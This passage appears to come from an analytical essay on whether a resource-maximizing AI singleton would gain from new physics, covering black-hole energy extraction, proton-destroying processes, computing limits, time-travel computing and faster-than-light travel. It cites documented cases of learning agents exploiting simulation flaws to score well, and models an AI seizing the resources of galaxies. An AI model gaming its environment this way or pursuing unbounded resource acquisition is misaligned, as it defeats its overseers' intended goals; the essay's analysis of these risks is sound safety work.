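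A black hole's spin can hold a lot of extractable energy. Tegmark estimates that a tenth of the mass of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would supply as much energy as Dyson spheres around 500 million suns. The agent can also draw energy from both the disk and the spin. If it feeds gas to a black hole so that the hole keeps spinning at the maximum rate, it gets 42% of the gas's mass-energy from the disk and later 29% of the remaining 58% from the spin, or about 59% in total.

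Evaporation promises more and is much less practical. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that quantum effects make a black hole glow like a hot object, and that it shrinks as it radiates. The time this takes, in the form given by Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Singularity Power* (2019), is

t = 5120π × t_P × (m / m_P)³

where m is the mass of the hole, m_P is the Planck mass (about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kg) and t_P is the Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). A hole of three solar masses would take 5 × 10⁶⁸ years. At present it wouldn't even shrink, because it takes in more energy from the radiation left over from the early universe than it gives off. An agent with no discount rate might not mind the wait, but it would need equipment that lasted as long.

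Small black holes evaporate quickly but are hard to feed. Louis Crane and Shawn Westmoreland proposed one that would have the mass of a very large ship but be about a thousand times smaller than a proton. Tegmark explains that to force a proton into it, the agent would have to give the proton at least a thousand times its mass-energy in kinetic energy. At least a tenth of that would come back as gravitons, hypothetical particles of gravity that are almost impossible to capture, so the agent would lose at least a hundred times the proton's mass-energy to release it once. Sandberg (2002) noted in a message to a mailing list that a shell collecting the radiation is a heat engine, so it can never turn all the heat into work.

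Some of these methods rest on better-tested physics than others. Fission reactors already work, and fusion powers stars and hydrogen bombs, though no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Astronomers have observed accretion, and general relativity, which gives the 29% and 42% figures, has passed every test so far. To use accretion or spin, the agent would still need the engineering to reach or make a black hole, build around it, and bring it fuel. Nobody has seen a black hole evaporate, and the last moments of evaporation depend on quantum gravity.

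### What is left to gain

Full conversion of mass to energy would yield about 140 times as much as fusion, but only 2.4 times as much as accretion at 42% efficiency and 1.7 times as much as accretion and black-hole spin together. The relevant comparison depends on whether the agent can use black holes. The nearest known one is about 1,500 light-years away, so a young AI confined to the solar system might stand to gain a factor of 140, at least until it could reach a black hole. A singleton with billions of years would have time to get there, and moving matter around a galaxy takes little energy. Even leaving the Milky Way from the Sun's position takes a speed of roughly 550 kilometres per second, at which an object's kinetic energy is about two millionths of its mass-energy.

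The agent would also benefit from collecting more fuel. Stars contain less than a tenth of all ordinary matter, and most of the rest is thin gas in and between galaxies. If the agent could gather even half of that gas, it would gain more energy than it could by converting the stars perfectly, without needing new physics.

Even so, a factor of 1.7 matters a lot to an agent that always wants more. Suppose it can already extract 59% of the energy in its matter, and it sees one chance in a million that an experiment would lead to full conversion. If it has ten billion galaxies, the most that Tegmark thinks anyone could settle, the expected gain equals the energy it can already extract from about 7,000 galaxies, which could justify using vast resources on the experiment.

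The energy available from ordinary matter could not justify an endless series of experiments at ever higher energies. Once the agent could extract 90% of that energy, all later discoveries together could increase the yield by only another 11%. Each further experiment would need a gain still left to pursue, and one success would capture most of what ordinary matter offers.

### Ways to destroy a proton

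A discovery would help most if it let the agent destroy baryons directly, anywhere, without a black hole. Physicists have several candidates.

The Standard Model already includes one process that releases nearly all of the energy in matter's mass. Its equations imply that the number of baryons isn't exactly constant. Nine quarks can turn into three antileptons by passing through a short-lived arrangement of the weak-force and Higgs fields called a sphaleron. The antileptons weigh far less than the quarks did, so nearly all of the energy in the quarks' mass is released. This practically never happens in ordinary conditions, because the quarks would have to cross an energy barrier of about 9 × 10¹² eV. The process becomes common at a temperature of around two quadrillion degrees, where particles have enough energy to cross the barrier.

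Tegmark imagines a "sphalerizer" that works like a diesel engine. It compresses matter to this temperature, lets the quarks turn into leptons, and then lets the hot mixture expand and do work. He is too confident when he writes that we already know the result. His evidence is that the early universe was this hot and came out of it with less than a billionth of its particles as ordinary matter. But nobody has observed a sphaleron process, and nobody knows how the early surplus of matter over antimatter arose, so the small remnant doesn't show what would happen to matter put into an engine.

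The fraction of the fuel that converts to energy also depends on what the fuel is, although Tegmark expects the engine to run on anything that contains quarks. A sphaleron process conserves the number of baryons minus the number of leptons. Hydrogen has one baryon and one electron, a difference of zero, so all of it could convert. In carbon or iron, about half of the baryons are neutrons, which have no matching electrons, and the standard calculation for hot matter implies that nearly a fifth of the baryons would survive.

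Building the engine looks much less promising than the physics behind it. At the required temperature, each quark has a few hundred times the mass-energy of a proton, so the engine would need hundreds of times more energy than it released. To break even, it would have to recover well over 99% of that input. Its contents would also be so dense that a ball of them more than about a centimetre across would collapse into a black hole. Tegmark leaves open how large the engine must be to keep light and neutrinos from leaking out.

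Another candidate comes from grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as forms of a single force that would appear at energies of about 10²⁵ eV. Many of these theories predict magnetic monopoles, particles that carry only a north or a south magnetic pole. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently found that contact with such a monopole could make a proton decay quickly. The unified force, which doesn't conserve baryon number, operates in the monopole's core, and the monopole's field draws the proton's quarks into it. The monopole survives, so a single monopole could destroy protons indefinitely at ordinary temperatures.

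No search has found a confirmed monopole. A monopole of the kind predicted by grand unified theories would have a mass of 10²⁵ eV or more, about a trillion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Even a collider of that energy might hardly ever make one, because the collision of two particles would have to produce a large, orderly arrangement of fields. The agent might do better to run long searches with detectors for monopoles left over from the early universe.

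*New physics in a nutshell, or Q-ball as a power plant* (Dvali, Kusenko and Shaposhnikov, 1997) describes the proposal that best fits the argument for colliders. It starts from new particles the Large Hadron Collider might find. If they have suitable properties, large numbers of them could condense into a Q-ball, a lump that stays together because its particles carry a conserved charge and have less energy together than apart. The field inside grows as the fourth root of the charge, so in a large enough Q-ball, processes that are extremely rare in empty space, including proton decay, would become common. The agent could feed in ordinary matter and collect the energy released.

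A Q-ball with a charge of about 10²³ might reach conditions otherwise found at energies of about 10¹⁷ eV. If each particle in it took about 10¹² eV to make, the whole Q-ball would take the mass-energy of only about 200 grams, although colliders turn very little of their power into new heavy particles. To reach the energies of grand unification, the Q-ball would need a charge of 10⁵⁶ and the mass of an asteroid about 40 kilometres across. Dvali and colleagues left open whether anyone could assemble such an object. The collider has since found none of the particles they hoped for.

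Their idea also weakens premise 4. They presented Q-balls as a way to study very high energies "without the need for building colliders of ever-increasing energies". An agent that found the right particles would have less reason to build a larger collider.

### Strange matter

Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might be more stable than any nucleus. Adding a third kind of quark lets more quarks occupy low-energy states, and the energy saved might outweigh the extra mass of the strange quarks. Ordinary matter would not change into this form by itself, because too many quarks would have to become strange at nearly the same moment.

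If Witten was right, a droplet of strange matter could grow by absorbing nuclei and release the difference in energy. In *Production of Metastable Strange-Quark Droplets in Relativistic Heavy-Ion Collisions* (1986), Gordon Shaw called this "the ultimate energy source", provided that strange matter has less than 938 million eV per baryon, roughly the mass-energy of a proton. In 1989 he and his colleagues proposed ways to grow droplets made in an accelerator.

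The energy released by turning ordinary matter into strange matter is uncertain. *Strangelets and the TeV-PeV cosmic-ray anisotropies* (2013) gives a range from millions to a billion eV per baryon. The upper end would mean converting all of the matter's mass to energy, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of ordinary nuclei. In the simplest model of quark matter, if strange matter had an energy much below 830 million eV per baryon, nuclei could dissolve into quark matter without strange quarks, and they don't. That leaves a yield of at most about 12% of the mass, which is some 16 times better than fusion but well below accretion.

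Positively charged droplets of strange matter would be easy to control, because they would repel nuclei and grow only if fed neutrons or fast-moving nuclei. Searches have found none. *Searches for Stable Strangelets in Ordinary Matter* reports that one type, which would be chemically similar to radon, makes up less than 10⁻²⁹ of the Earth's weight. Astronomical arguments against stable strange matter are less conclusive. If it existed, even a few slow droplets drifting through space should have turned every neutron star into a strange star, but *Cosmic ray strangelets* explains why the observed behaviour of neutron stars doesn't clearly rule out that they are all strange stars.

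Higher collision energies would not help much in the search for these droplets. Physicists look for them in collisions between heavy nuclei, and higher-energy collisions produce hotter debris, in which a loosely held together droplet is less likely to survive.

### Dark matter

The energy limit discussed so far applies only to ordinary matter, and dark matter is about five times as plentiful. If the agent could collect all the dark matter and convert both kinds of matter entirely to energy, it would have about 14 times as much energy as it could get from accretion of ordinary matter. No other candidate source would provide as much without an obvious contradiction.

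Dark matter would be hard to collect because it is spread very thin and passes through planets almost unimpeded. At the density astronomers infer near the Sun, the whole volume of the Earth contains less than a kilogram of it at any moment. Dark matter also has almost no friction, so it doesn't settle into a disk around a black hole and shine. A black hole could still capture it, and the agent could later recover part of the energy from the hole's spin or evaporation, but only particles that passed very close would fall in.

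Neutron stars might collect dark matter more efficiently, because they are extremely dense and their gravity pulls in particles from a wide area. *Dark matter, neutron stars and strange quark matter* (2010) considers dark-matter particles that gather in such a star and annihilate one another, converting all their mass into energy. Even if a neutron star near the Sun captured every particle that struck it, it would take in only tens of grams per second, and the power from annihilation would be about a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output.

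Whether dark matter can annihilate depends on what it consists of, which nobody knows. A collider might make dark-matter particles if they are light enough and respond to some force besides gravity. Physicists are also searching for these particles with underground detectors and telescopes. If one of these searches succeeded, the agent would learn how strongly dark matter interacts with other things, but it could not make the interaction stronger. An interaction much stronger than physicists expect would already have left traces in colliding galaxy clusters and in the detectors.

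### Dark energy

Dark energy makes up about 14 times as much of the universe as ordinary matter does, but it is spread extremely thinly, at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre. A volume the size of the Earth contains about as much dark energy as burning twelve tonnes of petrol releases.

The agent couldn't use even that. Energy does work only when it flows from a higher state to a lower one, as water does through a dam, and dark energy appears to be the same everywhere. The expansion it drives could in principle do work. A cable joining two distant galaxies, for example, would unwind as they moved apart and could turn a generator. But a kilogram of cable made from the strongest known material could deliver only about 6 × 10⁷ joules before it broke. The same kilogram would yield over half a billion times as much energy in an accretion disk.

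Vacuum decay would release dark energy by moving space to a lower-energy state. In Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb compares this to a burning front with dark energy as its fuel. A collision near the Planck energy might create a small bubble of lower-energy space. If the bubble were large enough, the energy gained from its volume would exceed the energy needed for its surface, and it would keep growing. Loeb calculates that turning all the dark energy into heat would warm everything behind the front to about 30 degrees above absolute zero.

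Nobody could harvest this energy. No signal can outrun the front, so a collector ahead of it would have no warning, and the particles and forces the collector depended on might no longer exist once the front had passed. In the usual theory, most of the released energy goes into the moving front itself. Even Loeb's heat would be useless if spread evenly, because an engine needs somewhere colder to release its waste heat.

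Knowledge of dark energy might be useful in another way. Tegmark points out that if dark energy faded over time, the expansion of the universe would eventually slow and the agent could keep reaching new galaxies. The agent would want to know whether this would happen before deciding how to use its fuel, but it would find out by measuring the expansion with telescopes.

### The candidates compared

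The gains below are upper limits for each candidate, relative to accretion at 42% and fusion at 0.7%. Yields are shares of the mass-energy of all ordinary matter available to the agent.

| Candidate | Largest gain over accretion | Largest gain over fusion | Physics it needs | Would a high-energy experiment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accretion and spin together | 1.4 times | 83 times | General relativity, already tested | No need |
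| Black-hole evaporation | 2.1 times | 130 times | Hawking radiation, never observed from a black hole | Only if collisions could make tiny black holes |
| Sphalerons | 2.4 times | 140 times | The Standard Model, in a process nobody has observed | Perhaps, somewhat above present energies |
| Monopole catalysis | 2.4 times | 140 times | A grand unified theory and a supply of monopoles | Hardly, even at 10²⁵ eV; a search for old monopoles might |
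| Q-balls | 2.4 times | 140 times | New particles with suitable properties | Yes, if it could make the particles |
| Strange matter | None | 16 times | Strange matter more stable than nuclei | Perhaps, but higher energies would help little |
| Dark matter | 14 times | 850 times | Its identity, and a way to collect it | Perhaps, if it responds to more than gravity |
| Dark energy, by vacuum decay | None that anyone could collect | None that anyone could collect | A lower-energy state of empty space | Only by destroying the experimenter |

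## Better computing substrates and physical exploits

Once the agent can use black holes to extract energy from ordinary matter, the mass-energy ceiling means it could less than double the energy it gets from each kilogram. But the computing it gets from each joule could improve by a factor of millions. For an AI that wants computing capacity for its own sake, that gain matters most, and any other resource-maximizing AI would use better computers to plan and design. Known physics sets several limits on computers, and present machines are very far from all of them.

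### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a choice between two values, 0 and 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If the memory looks the same after erasure whether it held a 0 or a 1, the information about which it held must have gone somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules.

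At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule can erase a hundred times as many. The agent can't get this saving with a refrigerator, because running one uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves. It would have to move its computers far from any star and let them radiate their heat away. A surface at 3 K radiates a hundred million times less power than the same surface at 300 K, so the agent would need at least a million times the radiating area to erase bits at the same rate.

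Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, compared this limit with present hardware. They measured efficiency in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one arithmetical operation such as a multiplication. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. At room temperature, the limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips were at about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, and the rest would need a different kind of hardware. They call their work a rough research note, but even if their figure were a thousand times too high, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about three thousand.

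A computer can also avoid most erasures. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three inputs. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only operations that lose no information. One such operation takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Repeating the operation restores the original three bits.

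A reversible computer of this kind draws energy from a battery for each operation and returns nearly all of it. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less heat than conventional ones. The computer needs extra memory and time, because it has to keep its intermediate results and later run backwards to clear them. It must also erase its errors, which dissipates at least the minimum energy per bit set by Landauer's principle. But if one operation in a trillion goes wrong and each error requires one erasure, the computer can in principle do a trillion operations while dissipating only the energy of one erasure.

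The energy needed to erase a bit may fall as the universe expands and the radiation that fills it cools. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilization could perform up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures by saving its energy for the far future. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that it needn't wait, because the universe already contains vast systems that could absorb the erased information. Both arguments rely only on known physical laws.

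### Limits on speed and memory

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer uses up. Its speed depends on the energy it contains. To flip a bit, a quantum system has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time

t = πħ / 2E

to do this. Lloyd concluded that a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Dividing the work among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

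His best-known example is a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if it could devote all its mass-energy to computing. A 100-gram processor from 2015 managed about 10¹², according to *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015). Real processors are so much slower partly because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), they also move millions of electrons for each operation, although one particle could be enough. The first steps of photosynthesis, by contrast, can run at the Margolus–Levitin limit.

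Physicists disagree about whether the theorem limits computing speed as Lloyd supposed. According to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), Margolus and Levitin themselves had the number of operations per second in mind. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) constructs theoretical systems that can compute arbitrarily fast at a given energy, provided the computation has enough steps. In Jordan's view, a real speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send that information. If he is right, the agent may have even more room for improvement under known physical laws.

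There is also a limit on memory, which Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. For one kilogram in one litre, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's laptop would hold far less. He estimated its memory by supposing that all its matter had turned into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which gives 2 × 10³¹ bits. New particles would hardly help. By his formula, ten thousand times as many kinds of light particle would increase this memory only tenfold.

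Nobody knows how to control such a computer, whose contents would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's total output, through the surface of a one-litre box, even if it made fewer than one error per ten billion operations.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of matter whose atoms stay intact. If each nucleus stored one bit and ordinary electrical forces between particles carried out the operations, the kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is about 10²⁷ times the speed per kilogram of the 2015 processor. Building such a computer would be extraordinarily difficult, but it would rely on the physics of atoms.

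For a patient singleton, a computer's speed matters less than the energy it wastes as heat. A computer that runs a thousand times more slowly for a thousand times as long does the same work, and slower machines usually waste less energy. The 10^10-fold difference in speed between intact matter and the ultimate laptop would therefore matter most to an agent in a hurry.

### Black holes as computers

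Packing energy more tightly lets a computer send signals across itself more quickly, but too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. *Information, information processing and gravity* (2007) combines this limit with the Margolus–Levitin theorem to show that a computer's maximum speed grows only in proportion to its radius. A computer one metre in radius could perform about 4 × 10⁷⁷ operations per second, but would need the mass of more than a hundred Earths. Black holes appear to reach this limit, so some physicists have suggested using them as computers.

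Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram black hole could store about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five thousand terabytes, and perform at most 10³² operations before evaporating after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Someone would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed the hole, then read the answer from the radiation it gave off. This can work only if the information comes back out. Lloyd thought string theory, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, suggested that it does, but said a full answer had to wait for the correct theory.

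The table compares his estimates for one kilogram with the 2015 processor scaled up to the same mass.

| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| Processors from 2015 | 10¹³ | Depends on the memory attached |
| Intact matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Radiation in a one-litre box | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰, for 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

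Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, are much more confident. They expect every sufficiently advanced civilization to end up with black-hole computers, because a black hole stores more information than anything else of the same size. Other objects, which they call saturons, store information by a similar mechanism, and engineers might one day make them from cold atoms. But packing more information into a saturon than a black hole of the same size could hold would make it collapse into a black hole.

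They recommend many small black holes over one large one. A black hole with n times the mass holds n² times as much information but takes n³ times as long to release it. One that releases its information in about a second would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes. Making it would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week.

This argument compares how much memory fits in a given size, but a resource-maximizing AI is short of matter, not space. By Lloyd's formula, a 1,200-tonne black hole holds about 5 × 10²² bits per kilogram. Intact matter storing one bit per nucleus holds about 200 times as many, and it doesn't evaporate. Much heavier black holes hold more per kilogram than intact matter, but they return the information far too slowly for most computing.

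The two accounts also differ on speed. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that a black hole takes about as long to process the information in any one of its bits as it does to lose half its mass. Taken literally, this means that a one-kilogram black hole could process each bit about once, or about 10¹⁶ operations in total, whereas Lloyd's figure is 10³². *Complexity, action, and black holes* conjectures that black holes are the fastest computers in nature, but notes that there is no tight argument for this as there is for storage.

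An agent that did want small black holes would probably need very powerful accelerators. A star can collapse into a black hole under its own weight, but nuclear forces stop anyone from making a microscopic one by piling up cold matter. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect builders to collide particles at very high energies. The agent would be using the accelerator for production, so it would have reason to build one only after it knew that black-hole computers were worthwhile.

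However, a collider experiment could reveal that microscopic black holes take little energy to make. The energy needed to make the smallest ones falls as the number of kinds of particle rises. About 100 kinds are known, counting each polarization separately. If there were about 10³² kinds, nearly all of them hidden from us, the energy needed would fall to about 10¹² eV, which the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Experimenters there have looked for microscopic black holes and found none.

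### What a physical exploit would be

Limits on computing can be predicted from known physical laws. The chance of finding a physical exploit is harder to assess. A physical exploit is a previously unknown or unused effect that lets an agent do something considered impossible or out of reach under accepted physics.

Some exploits would be new arrangements of matter under known laws, as the laser once was. Einstein described the process behind it in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960. Other exploits would depend on undiscovered laws. If our universe were a computer simulation, a flaw in the program might also be an exploit, but there is no evidence that we live in a simulation.

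The agent could find new arrangements of matter by testing materials or by calculating what known laws imply, and it would rarely need a collider for either. New laws could turn up wherever present theories fail, which need not be at high energy. One example would be the theory deeper than quantum mechanics that Kent hopes for. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that if the equations of quantum mechanics were even slightly nonlinear, a quantum computer could quickly solve problems that seem hopeless today. Physicists have looked for such a nonlinearity in precise, low-energy measurements on atoms and have found none.

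In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that physics might have exploits and that people should look for them. He imagined arranging "some kind of a crazy quantum mechanical system" to cause a buffer overflow. In an ordinary computer, a buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. Karpathy doubted that a person would ever find such an exploit in physics, and thought it would take a superintelligent AI of "a third generation", two generations after the systems people are now building.

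He drew an analogy with a simulated robot trained to run quickly across flat ground. It may instead learn to slide along on its back legs, because the program calculates friction incorrectly and the robot can draw endless energy from the error.

Learning systems often exploit flaws in their simulated environments. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes. The simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018) collects many similar cases. In one, a program evolving brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier found that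 a large enough braking force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulation then recorded a gentle landing, although a real one would have killed the pilot.

The analogy between simulated physics and nature is weak in an important respect. A physics engine, the part of a simulation that calculates how objects move, imitates Newton's laws, and its programmers take shortcuts to make it fast. The sliding robot gained energy because the program's friction differed from real friction. Nature doesn't imitate another set of rules, so it can't contain errors of this kind. If a machine produced energy that physicists couldn't account for, they would conclude that they had misunderstood the laws of physics.

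However, an agent's model of nature can contain errors. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which agreed with extensive observations until astronomers and physicists found situations where it failed. A superintelligence that found a similar failure in today's theories might be able to do things we believe are impossible.

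The AI might also learn that something it believed possible is not. Relativity, for example, ruled out the unlimited spacecraft speeds that Newton's laws allowed, but it also revealed how much energy matter contains.

A physics engine's errors occur in everyday events, such as a foot touching the floor, so learning agents inevitably run into them. The accepted theories of physics have passed every test in everyday conditions, so any remaining errors probably show up only in effects that are very small, very distant or very energetic. Trials in a simulation also take far fewer resources and carry less risk. OpenAI's agents played hundreds of millions of rounds before they discovered how to ride boxes, and no mistake could damage anything outside the program. Each collider run uses substantial resources, and vacuum decay would destroy the experimenter and prevent any further trials.

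The models engineers use in practice are much cruder than the accepted physical theories, and their errors are easier to exploit. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip that could tell two musical tones apart without a clock. Some parts of the circuit had no wired connection to the output, yet it stopped working properly when he disabled them. Evolution had used physical effects that designers of digital circuits deliberately ignore, all within known physics. An agent that searched for such exploits might find a great many, all at low energy.

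### Computing with time travel

A few hypothetical exploits would be so valuable that even a small chance of finding them could influence the agent's plans. One is the closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its starting point, so that a traveller who followed it would arrive in her own past. Kurt Gödel found in 1949 that the equations of general relativity allow such paths in some hypothetical universes.

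Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, worked out what a computer could do with a closed timelike curve. They used David Deutsch's 1991 rule that whatever enters the loop must be the same as what comes out. This rule avoids the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills her grandfather before he has children. Deutsch's version is consistent because the traveller is born with probability one half, and if she is born she goes back and kills him, so she is born with probability one half.

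This rule can let a computer find an answer without searching for it. Suppose the agent wants the one number from 0 to 3 that solves a problem, and the answer happens to be 2. It builds a machine that leaves the solution unchanged and adds 1 to any other number, with 3 going back to 0. The agent then sends the machine's output back in time to serve as its input. An input of 0 would produce an output of 1, which breaks the rule, and 1 and 3 fail in the same way. Only 2 is consistent, so the machine receives 2 as its input. For 100-bit numbers, an ordinary search might need 10³⁰ attempts, while this machine would still check just one.

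With a more elaborate loop, the computer could solve every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether White can force a win from a given Go position, on a board of any size, within as many moves as the board has points.

Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the long calculation. The final step records the answer in an extra bit and returns to the beginning. The only consistent history is an equal mixture of all the steps, each carrying the correct answer, so the computer can read it from any of them. Aaronson and Watrous proved that, under Deutsch's rule, neither classical nor quantum computers could do more than this with a closed timelike curve.

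They rejected the simpler idea of calculating for as long as necessary and sending the answer back to the start, because a calculation that lasts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years still has to take place, even if its owner sees the result first. The loop must also be accurate. Two operations that differ by an arbitrarily small amount can have entirely different consistent outcomes, so a tiny error could reverse the answer. But quantum error correction could keep the errors small enough in the loops that solve PSPACE problems.

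A computer like this would let the agent find excellent plans and designs within the laws it already knew. It would not provide more matter or energy, and it couldn't replace an experiment, since it could only work out the consequences of what the agent put into it.

The evidence against closed timelike curves is strong but not conclusive. Nobody has observed one. Gödel found them in universes that rotate as a whole, and astronomers see no sign that ours does. Wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant places, might be turned into time machines, but a traveller could pass through one only if something with negative energy held it open. In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics always prevent time machines, because the energy of empty space would build up without limit just as a closed timelike curve was about to form. His calculations relied on an approximation that fails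 at that moment, so a final answer requires a theory of quantum gravity.

Lloyd and others have proposed an alternative to Deutsch's rule. Under their rule, time travel would let computers solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

### Faster-than-light travel and the expansion of the universe

The agent's endowment is finite because it can't reach the most distant galaxies. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away. Astronomers can see matter that is now about 46 billion light-years away, so the visible universe has over 20 times the volume of the reachable part. An agent that could travel fast enough to reach all of it might increase its endowment by a factor of 20, and perhaps far more if the universe extends well beyond what we can see. No improvement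 in extracting energy from ordinary matter could add nearly as much.

*What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* gives faster-than-light travel as its example of what might be possible if our physics contains an error. Such travel would let the AI affect things outside its light cone, the region of spacetime that signals travelling at the speed of light can reach.

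Experiments give little reason to expect faster-than-light communication. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider travel only about three metres per second slower than light, and adding energy brings them closer to its speed but never to it. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but its members traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable. In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and gamma rays from a collision of two neutron stars. The two signals arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years. Entangled particles show correlations over any distance, but according to quantum theory nobody can use them to send a message.

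General relativity allows space itself to expand or contract at any rate. In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre described a "warp drive" that would shrink space in front of a ship and stretch it behind. Like a wormhole, it would need negative energy. Known effects produce tiny amounts of negative energy, but quantum theory seems to restrict these effects severely.

Faster-than-light travel would also make time travel possible if relativity is correct. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two events came first when light could not have travelled from one event to the other. If the agent sent a message faster than light and the reply also travelled faster than light, the reply could arrive before the agent sent the message. Any evidence against time machines is therefore evidence against faster-than-light travel, unless relativity fails in a way that gives events one true order.

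The agent might instead try to slow the expansion of the universe by switching off dark energy. But it would have to do so everywhere, and its actions couldn't affect a distant region before light could get there. It therefore couldn't influence galaxies that are already too far away to reach. The best-understood way to change the energy of empty space is vacuum decay, which would destroy whatever the agent hoped to save.

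Some theories treat dark energy as a field that responds to nearby matter, which might offer a safer way to control it. Since 2015, physicists have ruled out most versions of the simplest of these theories with tabletop experiments that measure the forces on falling atoms. The astrophysicist Dan Hooper suggested in 2018 that a civilization could use known physics to move distant stars closer together before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. This would preserve more of its endowment but would not raise the original limit.

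Suppose the agent still gives one chance in a billion that a particular collider would reveal a way to travel throughout the visible universe. If its endowment is ten billion galaxies, the expected gain is about 200 galaxies. But no accepted theory predicts an energy at which such travel becomes possible, so the agent has no clear reason to assign that chance to a collider when a telescope or a tabletop experiment might be just as likely to reveal it.

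## Whether known physics already suffices for engineering

Nobody who designs a battery, a bridge or a computer chip needs to know about the Higgs boson. Engineers rely on laws that physicists had mostly worked out by the 1930s, and later discoveries about elementary particles have hardly changed their work. If the same is true of everything the agent could build, then premise 2 fails for engineering, however much physics remains undiscovered.

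### How heavy particles drop out of the equations

Isaac Newton explained the orbits of the planets in 1687 without knowing what planets are like inside. Nuclear physicists understood a great deal about nuclei before anyone learned that protons and neutrons contain quarks. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) uses both examples to introduce a general method, effective field theory. Each such theory covers only the particles that matter below some energy. It includes every interaction between them that its symmetries permit, and experimenters measure the strength of each. Whatever happens at higher energies affects the theory only through those measured strengths. McCullough (2024), in *In Pursuit of New Paradigms*, argues that almost every paradigm shift in fundamental physics was the discovery of a new effective field theory.

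In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a theorem that explains why the method works. According to *Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026), at energies far below the mass-energy of a theory's heavy particles, those particles can only shift the constants of the theory that describes the light particles or cause effects that shrink as the heavy mass grows. Physicists call this decoupling. An undiscovered particle may, for instance, alter the electron's charge, but the measured charge that engineers use already includes that change.

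The remaining effects are very small. Relative to familiar effects, a typical one has a size of about

(E / Λ)²

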